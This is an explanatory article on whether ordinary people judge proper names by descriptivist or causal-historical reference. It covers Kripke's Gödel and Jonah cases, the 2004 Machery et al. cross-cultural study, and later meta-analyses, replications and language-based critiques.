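# Do Ordinary People Use Causal or Descriptive Reference? The Experimental Evidence

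## What are the rival theories, and what is the Gödel case?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, called its referent. A theory of reference explains how a word comes to have its referent. Philosophers have mostly argued about proper names, which look like the easiest case because each name has one bearer. Even names raise problems, as "Peano" shows. Most people who know the name have heard only that its bearer, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, discovered the basic axioms for the counting numbers, the "Peano axioms". In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of three lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, Saul Kripke says he had heard that Richard Dedekind found the axioms first and that Peano credited him in a footnote that later readers ignored.

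Suppose a student who has learned only the false story says "Peano was a genius". She may be talking about Peano and praising him for another man's work. Or she may be talking about Dedekind without knowing what he was called, since he did the one thing she associates with the name "Peano". Since 2004, experimenters have put stories like this to people without philosophical training in several countries, and the answers have varied. Machery, Mallon and colleagues began this line of experiments with *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (2004). They pointed out that philosophers judge theories of reference by how well they fit intuitions about such stories, and suspected that most philosophers assumed everyone else shared their intuitions.

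### Descriptivism

The view on which the student is talking about Dedekind is descriptivism. It goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, and Machery and colleagues reduce it to two claims:

- **D1.** Competent speakers associate a description with every name, that is, a set of properties they take its bearer to have.
- **D2.** A name refers to whatever object fits that description uniquely, or fits it best. If nothing fits it at all, or if many things do, the name has no referent.

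Descriptivism is a natural view. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, yet people can refer to him by name, and descriptions in their minds would explain how. Even Kripke, who set out to refute descriptivism, grants that the arguments for it are powerful.

The word "best" in D2 allows a speaker to be wrong about Aristotle's birthplace and still refer to Aristotle. Kripke describes the more careful versions of descriptivism as a vote among the properties a speaker believes the bearer to have, in which some properties count for more than others and trivial ones may count for nothing. The referent is the object that wins enough of the vote. To challenge descriptivism, one therefore needs a speaker whose important beliefs about the bearer are all false. The name "Peano" comes close to providing one, because most people have only one belief about Peano, and it is false.

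### The causal-historical theory

Kripke's alternative starts from how names spread. Parents name a baby and talk about it to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name passes from speaker to speaker as if along a chain. Machery and colleagues again give two claims:

- **C1.** Someone introduces a name in order to refer to a particular individual. It goes on referring to that individual as long as each user acquired it from an earlier user, in a chain that reaches back to the introduction.
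- **C2.** Speakers may associate descriptions with the name, but after its introduction these do nothing to settle its referent, who may fit none of them.

In Kripke's example, a man in the street may be able to say only that the physicist Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", which is equally true of Feynman's colleague Murray Gell-Mann. By D2, the man's use of "Feynman" should fail to refer, because many people fit the description. Kripke thinks it plainly refers to Feynman. The speaker need not remember where he heard the name, and if he misremembers, the chain through which the name actually reached him still determines whom he refers to.

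Not every causal chain from a name to a person is enough for reference. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor but does not refer to him, so Kripke adds that the hearer must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person he got it from. A chain also runs from "Santa Claus" to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not refer to that saint. Kripke does not claim to have solved these problems. He calls his proposal a better picture of reference and doubts that anyone will find exact conditions. C1 and C2 therefore simplify the view he defended.

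He also accepts that descriptions can play a role when something is first named. If Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he could only describe it as whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others. The London police may have introduced "Jack the Ripper" in the same way. Kripke even allows that a person could privately decide to use "Gödel" for whoever proved a certain theorem, and would then refer to that person, whoever he turned out to be. He objects that most of us don't do this, which is a claim about speakers that experiments can test.

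### The Gödel case

In everyday life the two theories almost always pick out the same person, because the person at the start of the chain is usually the one who did the famous deed. Hansen (2015) explains in the survey *Experimental Philosophy of Language* that a test therefore needs a story in which the chain leads to one person and the description fits someone else, or nobody.

Kripke's best-known story of this kind concerns the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which means roughly that no consistent list of axioms of a suitable kind is enough to prove every truth about the whole numbers. Many people have heard nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to suppose that the proof was really the work of a man named Schmidt, whose body was later found in Vienna in mysterious circumstances. His friend Gödel somehow got hold of the manuscript and has been credited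 with the proof ever since.

By D1, an ordinary speaker associates the name "Gödel" with the description "the man who discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the story, only Schmidt fits that description, so by D2 the name refers to Schmidt, and the speaker has been talking about him all along. By C1, the name refers to Gödel because the chain of users leads back to him, and by C2 the false description makes no difference. Kripke rejects the descriptivist result that we are referring to Schmidt, writing "We simply are not."

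In the version Machery and colleagues wrote for their participants, the speaker is a student named John. They ask whether John, when he uses "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit for it. The story is called a vignette, and the vignette and its question together are called a probe. Choosing the real discoverer is the descriptivist answer, and choosing the thief is the causal-historical answer. Each answer is named for the theory that predicts it, but a participant can choose the real discoverer for reasons that have nothing to do with descriptivism.

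Kripke expected some listeners to find the Gödel story odd, so he went straight on to Peano and then to Columbus, whom many people think of as the first person to realise that the earth is round. If descriptivism were right, he argues, people who say "Columbus" would be referring to some ancient Greek. Jason Stanley, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2008), noted that the 2004 experimenters had used the invented story and had not tried to show that mathematicians in Hong Kong think "Peano" refers to Dedekind.

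A descriptivist could respond to the Gödel case by saying that speakers associate "Gödel" with the description "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof", which fits Gödel even in the story. Kripke has two replies. First, suppose most people have learned that Dedekind discovered Peano's axioms, but one speaker still credits Peano. The description "the man to whom people commonly attribute the axioms" now fits Dedekind, so the proposal implies that this speaker's "Peano" refers to Dedekind. Yet the speaker surely still has a false belief about Peano. Second, the proposal is circular. People can attribute a theorem to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so if everyone's use of the name depended on everyone else's attributions, nobody could begin using it to refer to him.

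Some later descriptivists have built theories on which Kripke is right about the Gödel case, which is why Machery and colleagues use "descriptivism" only for the simple, traditional kind. Their probe cannot distinguish the newer theories from the causal-historical theory, because both imply that John is talking about the thief.

### The Jonah case

The descriptions people associate with a name can also be false of everyone. According to the biblical scholars Kripke had read, there was a real prophet Jonah, but no fish swallowed him, he never went to Nineveh to preach, and almost everything else in the book about him is legend. The remaining description, that he was a Hebrew prophet, is true of many people.

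By D2, "Jonah" then refers to no one. By C1, it refers to the prophet, provided the legend grew up around a real man and the name was passed down from him. Kripke finds it natural to say that Jonah existed but that nobody did the things people say he did. If the legend did not grow up around a real man, there is no one at the start of the chain, and the name has no referent on the causal-historical theory either.

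Descriptivism predicts that John is talking about the wrong man in the Gödel case, and that the speaker in the Jonah case is talking about nobody. But Kripke notes that one can say "the Jonah of the book never existed" in the way one can say that the Hitler of Nazi propaganda never existed, without doubting that the real Hitler did. A participant who says that the hero of a legend is fictional might likewise mean only that nobody fits the legend's portrayal, without denying that the legend is about a real person.

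### Water and Twin Earth

The same dispute arises over natural kind terms, which are words for kinds found in nature, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger". Descriptivists hold that "water" refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with the word, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain". Hilary Putnam challenged this view in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975).

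Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants speak English, but the liquid they call "water" is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. It tastes like water, quenches thirst, and fills the seas, and at normal temperatures nobody could tell it from water. Putnam then considers one speaker from each planet in about 1750, before chemists on either planet could have found the difference. The two speakers have the same thoughts and feelings, including the same beliefs about what they call "water".

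If the description settled the referent, the word would cover both liquids for both speakers, since both liquids fit it. Putnam holds that the Earth speaker's word already covered H2O and not XYZ, and that the Twin Earth speaker's covered XYZ and not H2O. He argues from how people teach the word. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means that water is whatever is the same liquid as this, and as most of the stuff that people around here call "water". Finding out whether something is the same liquid can take a great deal of science. An Earth speaker in 1750 who called a bucket of XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Local samples fix the reference of a kind term roughly as the original bearer fixes the reference of a name.

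Putnam counts two samples as the "same liquid" if they share the important physical properties, which he takes to be microstructural. A reader who thinks the important properties of water are its taste and its ability to quench thirst could accept everything he says about pointing at samples and still conclude that XYZ is water.

### What the name refers to and whom the speaker has in mind

The phrase "talking about" can cover two things. Kripke imagines two people who see a man in the distance and take him for Jones. "What is Jones doing?" asks one. "Raking the leaves," says the other. The man is in fact Smith. The semantic referent of "Jones", the person the name picks out in the language, is Jones. The speaker's referent is Smith, since in some sense the two are talking about the man they can see. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), Kripke tentatively defined the speaker's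 referent as the object the speaker wishes to talk about on that occasion and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent (quoted in the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*).

The distinction matters for the Gödel case. Suppose someone who knows nothing of the theft reads the proof and remarks that Gödel used a clever trick in the third step. She is interested in whoever wrote the proof, and Kripke allows that in some sense she may be referring to Schmidt, but he denies that this gives the name a second meaning. He thinks that if she learned the facts, she would take back the remark and stop using "Gödel" in that way. Theories of reference for names are theories of semantic reference, but asking whom John is talking about does not make clear that the experimenter means semantic reference.

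### Continuity rules

A theory of reference is also useful in practice when people's beliefs about the world change. A continuity rule is a rule for deciding which thing, under a new theory of the world, counts as the thing an old word or value was about. Suppose a village promised in 1750 to always keep its horse trough full of water. Chemists later discover that the lake the villagers have always drawn from contains H2O, while a spring in the district that nobody had used contains a look-alike liquid, XYZ. Would the villagers keep the promise by filling the trough from the spring?

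Descriptivism suggests finding whatever, under the new theory, best fits what people believed about the thing. The liquid in the spring then counts as water, since XYZ is clear and drinkable and behaves exactly as the villagers expected water to behave. The causal-historical theory suggests finding out what substance people first applied the word to and counting only that substance. The liquid in the spring then doesn't count as water, although nobody in 1750 could have known that.

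The two rules also fail in different cases. If nothing fits the old beliefs, as in the Jonah case, the word refers to nothing under the descriptive rule, but it can still refer to the original thing under the causal-historical rule. If there was never an original thing, or if the samples were a mixture, the causal-historical rule gives no clear answer.

Values raise the same problem as words. Putnam maintains that the Greek word for gold in Archimedes' day covered the same metal that "gold" covers now, even if some pieces of other metal would then have passed every available test. He also remarks that most people want a gold wedding ring to be gold, not just look like it. Suppose a man of Archimedes' time wanted a gold ring and all his life wore one made of one of those other metals. By the causal-historical rule, he never got what he wanted. By the descriptive rule, he did if he thought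 of gold only as a heavy, yellow metal that passed the tests, but not if he also thought of it as the metal that other gold things are made of.

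## What did the 2004 study find?

Machery and colleagues gave Gödel stories to students in New Jersey and Hong Kong, expecting the two groups to answer differently, and they did. Most of the American answers were causal-historical and most of the Hong Kong answers were descriptivist, though more than four in ten of the American answers were descriptivist too.

### Why the researchers expected a difference

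The prediction came from cultural psychology. In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) distinguish two styles of thought. In holistic thought, which they consider more typical of East Asians, a person attends to a thing's whole setting and explains events by the thing's relationships with its surroundings. In analytic thought, which they consider more typical of Westerners, a person separates the thing from its setting, categorises it by its attributes, and explains its behaviour by rules about the category.

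Nisbett and colleagues find the same contrast in antiquity. Aristotle said a stone falls because it has a property he called "gravity". Chinese thinkers looked for forces acting across a whole field, and they correctly explained the tides. Nisbett and colleagues speculate that such differences grew out of social life, because the Greeks prized personal freedom and open debate while the Chinese prized harmony and mutual obligation, and so people in the two societies learned to pay attention to different things.

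Machery and colleagues relied mainly on findings from this research that East Asians leaned more on similarity when categorizing things, while Westerners paid more attention to causes when describing and classifying them. The theories of reference seem to divide along the same line, since descriptivism relies on a match between a thing and a description, and the causal-historical theory relies on a causal chain. So the researchers predicted more causal-historical answers from Westerners and more descriptivist answers from East Asians. Two of them, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, had already reported with Jonathan Weinberg that judgments about philosophers' thought experiments on knowledge differ between cultures.

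### How the experiment worked

The participants were undergraduates at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong, who answered on paper in a classroom. The researchers used a background questionnaire to decide who counted as Western or Chinese. They excluded nine of the 40 Rutgers students as non-Western. In Hong Kong they excluded one student as non-Chinese and another who left the questionnaire blank. That left 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. Everyone read the stories in English. The University of Hong Kong teaches in English, and all the participants there spoke it fluently.

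Each student read four stories, and the researchers varied the order. Two followed the Gödel case, one about John, Gödel and Schmidt and the other about Ivy, a high-school student in Hong Kong. Ivy has been taught only one thing about the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih, that he was the first to work out the exact times of the solstices. In the story, he stole the discovery from another astronomer, who died soon afterwards, and nobody ever noticed the theft. Both stories ended by asking whom the character is "talking about" when using the name "Gödel" or "Tsu Ch'ung Chih".

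The other two stories followed the Jonah case and were much longer. In one, German students learn that Attila was a merciless king who drove out the Romans and founded Germany, but none of this happened. The legend began with Raditra, a gentle nobleman who ruled a small area in what is now Poland. Over the centuries, peasants embellished the tale until nothing in it was true, and the name gradually changed from "Raditra" to "Attila". Participants had to say whether a German student who says today that Attila drove the Romans from Germany is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person who does not exist. In the Chinese counterpart, schoolchildren in Guangzhou believe in Chan Wai Man, a nobleman who robbed the rich to feed the poor, and that legend began with a kindly monk called Leung Yiu Pang. Choosing Raditra or the monk is the causal-historical answer, and choosing the fictional person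 is the descriptivist one.

The researchers scored each causal-historical answer 1 and each descriptivist answer 0. They then added up each student's scores on the two Gödel stories and, separately, on the two Jonah stories, so each total could be 0, 1 or 2. Halving a group's mean total gives the proportion of its answers that were causal-historical.

### The results

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a pilot with 19 Western students at the College of Charleston and 32 students in Hong Kong, using two other stories modelled on the Gödel case. The table shows the mean scores from the pilot and the main experiment.

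| Stories | American students | Hong Kong students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories, main experiment | 1.13 (56.5%) | 0.63 (31.5%) |
| Jonah stories, main experiment | 1.23 (61.5%) | 1.32 (66%) |
| Gödel stories, pilot | 1.42 (71%) | 0.65 (32.5%) |

In the main experiment, the difference on the Gödel stories was statistically significant, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two populations did not really differ. The pilot had found a larger gap in the same direction. The Hong Kong figure was nearly the same in both rounds, but the Charleston students in the pilot gave causal-historical answers noticeably more often than the Rutgers students in the main experiment. Only 19 students took part at Charleston, so the difference between the two American groups could be due to chance.

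The researchers also tested each Gödel story separately and found a significant difference between the two groups on both. For the story about Gödel himself, Li's *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions* (2021) reports that 58% of answers at Rutgers and 29% in Hong Kong were causal-historical. For the story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, the published test result corresponds to about 55% and 32%. The Hong Kong students gave mostly descriptivist answers even when the story was set in their own city and the name was Chinese, so unfamiliar European names cannot fully explain the difference.

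The prediction failed for the Jonah stories. Hong Kong students chose the causal-historical answer slightly more often than Americans, but the difference was not statistically significant. Machery and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too long and complicated to produce meaningful answers. Or students in both groups may have found it uncharitable to conclude that a speaker is talking about nobody, and so chose the only real person available.

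### What the researchers concluded

The results fit the idea of Machery and his colleagues that Westerners attend more to causes, but the researchers had not measured or varied how much anyone did so, and so could not say that this produced the difference. They also could not rule out that the two groups had understood the question differently, because its wording was nearly the same in every Gödel story. Other researchers later took up that possibility. Machery and his colleagues also wanted experiments on other kinds of words, such as natural kind terms. To the complaint that "East Asian" and "Western" are crude labels, they replied that finer groupings should show even stronger differences. That may be so, but 41 students at one English-speaking university are a small, narrow sample of East Asia.

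The order of the options may also have influenced the answers. Both Gödel stories list the descriptivist answer first, and both Jonah stories list the causal-historical answer first. The Hong Kong students chose the first option about two-thirds of the time in both kinds of story, so a habit of picking the first option could explain some of their answers. The Rutgers students chose the first option 44% of the time in the Gödel stories and 62% of the time in the Jonah stories.

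Machery and colleagues nevertheless argued that philosophers have no right to assume without evidence that everyone shares their intuitions about reference. Answers also varied a great deal within each group, and the same person may judge one way on one occasion and the other way on another. The researchers thought that counting only the considered intuitions of trained philosophers "smacks of narcissism in the extreme", since years of selection and training may merely have reinforced those intuitions. If philosophers are instead doing something like linguistics, using intuitions to uncover the rules behind ordinary speakers' use of names, they need to collect intuitions from many kinds of speakers, because names might work differently in different communities. Either way, on this argument, philosophers cannot settle how names refer by reflection alone.

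### Were the statistics sound?

Critics later objected to the main statistical test. The researchers had used a t-test, which compares the averages of two groups and works best when scores cluster around the average. The students' scores, which could only be 0, 1 or 2, did not. The Rutgers mean of 1.13 and published standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.88 are possible for 31 students only if 14 of them gave the causal-historical answer to both Gödel stories, seven to one story, and ten to neither. Scores of 1, the closest to the average, were therefore the least common. Adding the answers together also assumes that the two stories are interchangeable measures of the same thing, which nobody had shown.

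The researchers saw part of the problem themselves, so they also tested each story separately with a chi-squared test, which compares the proportions of the two answers directly and makes no assumption about averages. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the chi-squared value had to exceed 3.84. It was 6.02 for the Gödel story and 3.89 for the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story. If one more student in Hong Kong had given the causal-historical answer to the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story, the difference would no longer have been significant.

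The finding does not depend on the t-test, but one of the two results in the main experiment barely held. The pilot found the same pattern with different stories and students, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, the samples were so small that the size of the difference remained very uncertain until other researchers repeated the experiment.

### Do styles of thought explain the difference?

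Ostertag (2013), in *The 'Gödel' effect*, accepts that the answers conflict but argues that the differences Nisbett described don't explain why. The definitions of the two styles give some reason to agree. Concluding that "Gödel" refers to Schmidt looks like analytic thought, because a reader can take one attribute, having proved the theorem, and apply the rule that the name refers to whoever has it. To conclude that the name refers to Gödel, a reader might consider where John got the name and how other people use it, which looks more like holistic thought. On this reading, Nisbett's theory predicts more causal-historical answers in Hong Kong, but the study found fewer.

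*US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* repeated a task that illustrates the difficulty. People decide whether a cow goes better with a chicken or with grass. The analytic choice is the chicken, because both are animals, and the holistic choice is grass, because cows eat it. Someone who picks grass relies on a relationship between two things that look nothing alike. The causal-historical theory also links a name to its bearer through a relationship, whatever the bearer is like.

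Nisbett and colleagues hold that East Asians do look for causes, but in the whole field, while Westerners concentrate on the object. The prediction therefore depends heavily on the narrower findings about how people classify things, which are only distantly related to how they decide whom John is talking about. The Jonah stories cast further doubt on the connection. Two-thirds of the Hong Kong answers traced a name back through centuries of retelling to a man whom no part of the legend describes, which is surprising if these students were reluctant to think in terms of causal history. The researchers' suggestion about charity would explain this result, but then only the Gödel stories would support their hypothesis about causes.

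Psychologists have also questioned the broad contrast between East and West. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, used simple perceptual tasks to compare analytic and holistic thinking. In some tasks of this type, people pick out a single shape within a pattern or recognise the larger pattern that many small parts make up. The team reports in the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026) that they found no clear divide between East and West among almost a thousand people, and that the Filipino participants performed much like the Slovak ones. Because these tasks tested perception, they tell us little directly about whether people classify things by similarity or by cause. But the results make it riskier to explain a difference between two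 groups of students by a general difference between East and West.

Ostertag also argues that it made sense to expect cultural differences in thinking to affect answers to the Gödel story only if Kripke used the story both to refute descriptivism and to establish the causal-historical theory. In Ostertag's view, Kripke did not intend it to do both. Kripke's verdict was that we are not referring to Schmidt. A reader can agree without having any view about how names get their referents, so it is unclear why a habit of thinking about causes should make agreement more likely. Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012), in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, go further and argue that experiments on this story do not really bear on the choice between the two theories.

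If Ostertag is right, the 2004 result lacks an explanation, and Li noted in 2021 that researchers had still paid surprisingly little attention to its cause. But a student who understood the question as the researchers meant it, and who answered that John is talking about Schmidt, still disagreed with Kripke about the case, whatever led her to that answer.

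## Does the East–West difference hold up?

The 2004 result came from 72 students, plus 51 in the pilot. Other researchers repeated the experiment in other countries and languages and with other stories, with mixed results. Van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020) combined these studies in a meta-analysis, *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, and found that East Asians on average give fewer causal-historical answers to Gödel stories than Westerners. But the gap is smaller than in 2004, and it disappears in other kinds of story.

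### Pooling 13 studies

Van Dongen and colleagues looked for experiments among 482 works that cite the 2004 paper, and added four studies from other sources. They kept the studies that gave participants exactly two answers to choose from, one for each theory, and whose participants they could sort into Westerners and East Asians. That left 13 studies, including the original, with 61 probes, 4,691 participants and 8,959 answers. Most of the Western samples came from the United States and most of the East Asian ones from Hong Kong, but others came from France, the Netherlands, Japan and Mongolia.

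The team calculated two sets of averages. One covers all the probes, including Jonah stories and newer ones, regardless of how researchers worded the question. The other covers only Gödel stories in the original design, so it shows whether the 2004 finding can be repeated.

The results use four statistical terms. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the average, calculated by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time. A 95% prediction interval is a range for the result of the next study, and it is wider because studies differ from one another. Heterogeneity is the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences between the probes rather than chance. Relative risk is here the share of causal-historical answers among Westerners divided by the share among East Asians, so 1 means no difference and 1.5 means that Westerners gave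 such answers at one and a half times the rate.

| Causal-historical answers | Average | Confidence interval | Prediction interval | Heterogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes, Westerners | 58% | 52–62% | 35–77% | 82% |
| All probes, East Asians | 50% | 41–59% | 19–80% | 88% |
| All probes, relative risk | 1.18 | 1.09–1.27 | 0.96–1.44 | 47% |
| Original Gödel design, Westerners | 55% | 50–59% | 35–77% (probably a misprint) | 22% |
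| Original Gödel design, East Asians | 36% | 32–41% | 26–48% | 53% |
| Original Gödel design, relative risk | 1.36 | 1.20–1.54 | 1.03–1.80 | 30% |

Both confidence intervals for the relative risk lie wholly above 1, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be a fluke. In the 2004 experiment, however, the relative risk for the Gödel stories was about 1.8, well above the pooled 1.36. (Dividing 55% by 36% gives about 1.5. The pooled figure is lower probably because it uses only probes that researchers gave to both groups, while the separate shares also draw on studies of one group alone.)

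The results for Westerners are less favourable to Kripke than the 2004 paper suggested. On the story that many philosophers took to refute descriptivism, Westerners split 55 to 45 in favour of the causal-historical answer, and the confidence interval extends to an even split. Van Dongen and colleagues therefore do not consider it established that most Westerners give the causal-historical answer to Gödel stories, though they do consider it established that most East Asians give the descriptivist one.

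Across all probes, East Asian participants' answers split evenly between descriptivist and causal, because their preference for descriptivist answers comes almost entirely from Gödel stories. The team analysed the other stories, most of which were Jonah stories, separately and found no difference between the groups. So the 2004 Jonah result, which went against the prediction, has held up along with the Gödel result.

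The published paper gives a prediction interval of 35–77% for Western answers to the original Gödel design, which can hardly be right. It is identical to the interval for Western answers to all probes. It is also 42 points wide, while the interval for East Asian answers to the same design is only 22, even though those answers vary more from study to study. The Western interval was probably copied from the line above by mistake. Correcting it would not change the conclusion, because the confidence interval already reaches 50%, so any prediction interval would include 50%.

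The paper also gives the relative risk for the non-Gödel stories as 0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.20. A relative risk cannot be negative, but the numbers make sense as logarithms, which the team used in its plots. Converted back, they mean that Westerners gave causal-historical answers about 1.08 times as often as East Asians, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.22. That interval includes 1, which is consistent with the paper's statement that there was no cultural difference on these stories.

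Van Dongen and colleagues found no sign in their meta-analysis that researchers had held back negative results, though one of their checks is less reliable when studies differ as much as these do. They also scored each study on nine methodological criteria, and none met all nine. No study showed that its question was a valid and reliable measure, and none clearly had a representative sample. Averaging removes some of the chance error in small studies, but it does not help if they all use a poor question.

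### How a real difference can fail to appear

Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, had 20 research teams in eight countries repeat 40 studies from the field. About 70% of the findings replicated, but the 2004 finding about names did not. Members of the group that later wrote the meta-analysis ran that replication, giving the four original stories to 181 people. The Westerners were Dutch, and the East Asians, unlike those in the 2004 study, were not from the University of Hong Kong.

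A failure of this kind can happen even if there is a real average difference. Suppose that 49% of Westerners and 36% of East Asians would give the causal-historical answer, a relative risk of 1.36. If researchers put one Gödel story to 90 people from each group, they would find a statistically significant difference only about four times in ten. With groups as small as those of 2004, they would find one about one time in five, and only when chance had made the gap in their sample much larger than the true gap. Giving each person two Gödel stories would improve the odds somewhat. Still, these low odds may explain why the first published gap was larger than the later average, and why a competent replication could miss the difference.

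The true difference also seems to vary from study to study. The prediction interval for the Gödel stories runs from 1.03 to 1.80, so the gap in the next population studied might be almost nil or as large as in 2004. As usually calculated, this interval leaves out the extra chance error of a small new sample, so observed results could vary even more. Van Dongen and colleagues therefore say that the failed replication in Cova's project is not surprising.

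A commenter on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* went further and called the failed replication an outlier, since several independent groups had found the effect. The commenter also objected that the replications of studies on demographic differences had too few participants to detect effects of that size. The objection about sample size is sound, but "outlier" seems too strong, because studies that vary this much should occasionally find almost no difference.

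Van Dongen and colleagues tested whether changes to the original design could explain why results vary. Such changes accounted for about 47% of the variation in Western answers and 64% in East Asian answers. But the East Asian analysis used 22 predictors to explain 46 results, and a model with so many predictors can fit chance patterns in the data. No single change mattered in all three analyses (Westerners, East Asians, and the comparison between them).

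### Did the language of the test create the difference?

The Hong Kong students in the 2004 study read about Gödel in English, their second language. In *Are Cantonese Speakers Really Descriptivists?* (2010), Barry Lam gave new stories to native Cantonese speakers in Cantonese and to native English speakers in English. The two groups did not differ in the way the 2004 study would predict. Lam suggested that the original gap might reflect how well participants understood English rather than a difference in their judgments about names.

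Lam tested only 69 people, and he changed the stories as well as the language. We therefore cannot know whether the Cantonese speakers answered differently because they were reading Cantonese or because the stories were not about Gödel. In the meta-analysis, Lam's stories were a significant predictor of East Asian answers and the language of testing was not, but this is weak evidence because the analysis had so many predictors. Machery and colleagues responded to Lam in the same year by translating the Gödel story into Chinese, and found the cultural difference again. Poor English cannot explain this result, because the participants were reading in their first language.

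Translation also complicates the comparison, as Izumi, Kasaki and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East–West Variation*. In English, the answer "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" contains "the", which shows that the phrase picks out one particular person. Chinese and Japanese have no articles, so the literal counterpart is a bare phrase, something like "person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic", which can mean either "the person who" or "a person who". If participants in Tokyo read the options differently from participants in New Jersey, the two groups answered different questions.

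Izumi and colleagues ran two experiments in Japanese that controlled for this ambiguity. Some versions added *sono* (roughly "that") to tie the phrase to a person already mentioned in the story. They concluded that Japanese judgments about names may not differ from those of English speakers. Their study was by far the largest in the meta-analysis, with 1,283 participants, more than a quarter of the total, and the wording with *sono* was another significant predictor of East Asian answers. But they tested only Japanese speakers, so any comparison with English speakers relies on answers that other researchers collected under different conditions.

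The missing article can't explain the 2004 result either, since everyone in that study read English. To attribute the whole gap to language, a sceptic would have to blame weak English where East Asians read English and ambiguous phrases where they read their own language. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence if two unrelated faults pushed the answers in the same direction each time. It is more plausible that translation affects the size of the gap, and perhaps removes it in some Japanese versions, but that language doesn't account for all of it.

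### Disagreement within each culture

The disagreement within each group is larger than the difference between the groups, though it has drawn less attention. Based on the pooled shares for the original Gödel design, two randomly chosen Westerners will give different answers about 50% of the time, compared with about 51% for a randomly chosen Westerner and East Asian. Knowing that two people come from different cultures is therefore almost no help in predicting whether they will agree on the Gödel story, although it helps a little in predicting each person's answer.

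Beebe and Undercoffer (2016), in *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions*, tested whether either kind of disagreement came from flaws in the stories. They ran two experiments, with 207 and 406 participants, using Gödel and Jonah stories. They controlled for uncertainty about whose point of view the question called for, and for how people interpret what a speaker is trying to do by saying something. They also controlled for anchoring, the tendency to hold on to whatever one learns first. In the original story, readers first hear that John has learned that Gödel proved the theorem, and only later that Schmidt did the work. Beebe and Undercoffer moved Schmidt's proof to the beginning.

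After these changes, people still disagreed, both between cultures and within them. If careless reading or a badly ordered story had caused the disagreement, we would expect it to nearly disappear as the materials improved. In the pooled results for Gödel stories with a clarified question, 66% of Western answers were causal-historical, compared with 39% of East Asian answers.

In other experiments from 2015, Beebe and Undercoffer varied the morality of the act in the story. For example, the man in Gödel's position might take the credit to help the real discoverer instead of robbing him. The bearer's honesty plays no role in fixing what a name refers to under either theory of reference. Yet in the meta-analysis, the moral character of the act significantly predicted Western participants' answers, and the well-meaning version significantly predicted East Asian participants' answers too. Some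 participants may have been expressing a view about who deserves the credit, and others may have found one man more interesting to talk about.

The people who reject the causal-historical answer may also not all be descriptivists. Islam and Baggio's *Kripkeans of the World, Unite!* (2020) replicated the results of Machery and colleagues, but the participants who did not follow the causal-historical theory did not answer consistently with descriptivism either. When a task offers only two options, participants who are confused, undecided or thinking about something else are still counted as holding one of the two views.

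### Children in the United States and China

If the cultural difference is real, the age at which it appears could help explain it. Courses in science or philosophy might produce a gap that first appears at university, but they couldn't explain one in early childhood. In *What is in a Name?*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, with an average age of about seven, along with 47 adults in each country.

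Children of that age find it hard to say whom a character is "talking about", so the researchers used a truth-value judgment, in which participants say whether a sentence is true or false. In one of their stories, a dog called Max wins the Super Dog Race but gets so excited that he runs on to the North Pole, and nobody sees him again. Pickles finishes second and stops at the line. The announcer, who slept through the finish, assumes Pickles won and tells every newspaper. Years later, Tom and Emily learn at school that Pickles won the race, and they know nothing else about him. When their father asks who won, Emily says it was Pickles.

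Emily's sentence is true if "Pickles" refers to whichever dog fits her only description, the one that won the race. It is false if the name refers to the dog originally given it, which came second. So "yes" counts as the descriptivist answer and "no" as the causal-historical one. Tom answers the father by naming a third dog, Blaze. His answer is false on either theory and served to check that participants were following the story.

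In the United States, 60% of the children's answers and 65% of the adults' were causal-historical. In China, the figures were 37% and 48%. The difference between the countries was statistically significant, and the researchers found no reliable difference between children and adults. Seven-year-olds made mistakes on 14% to 20% of the sentences that had a clear answer, but if some were guessing, that would have moved the children's results in both countries towards 50% and narrowed the gap.

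The Chinese participants heard or read the stories in Chinese, with Chinese names, so weak English could not have affected their answers. They also said yes or no to a sentence instead of choosing between two descriptions. Emily's sentence contains a description, which has no article in Chinese, but only one dog won the race, so it makes little difference whether participants read it as "the dog that won" or "a dog that won".

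The Chinese adults gave the descriptivist answer more often than the Americans, but they split almost evenly, so this task does not show that most Chinese adults are descriptivists. Many participants in both countries gave the descriptivist answer to one story and the causal-historical answer to the other. Li and colleagues suggest that people in both groups have several ways of deciding whom a name refers to and switch between them, and they warn against calling any culture purely descriptivist or purely causal-historical.

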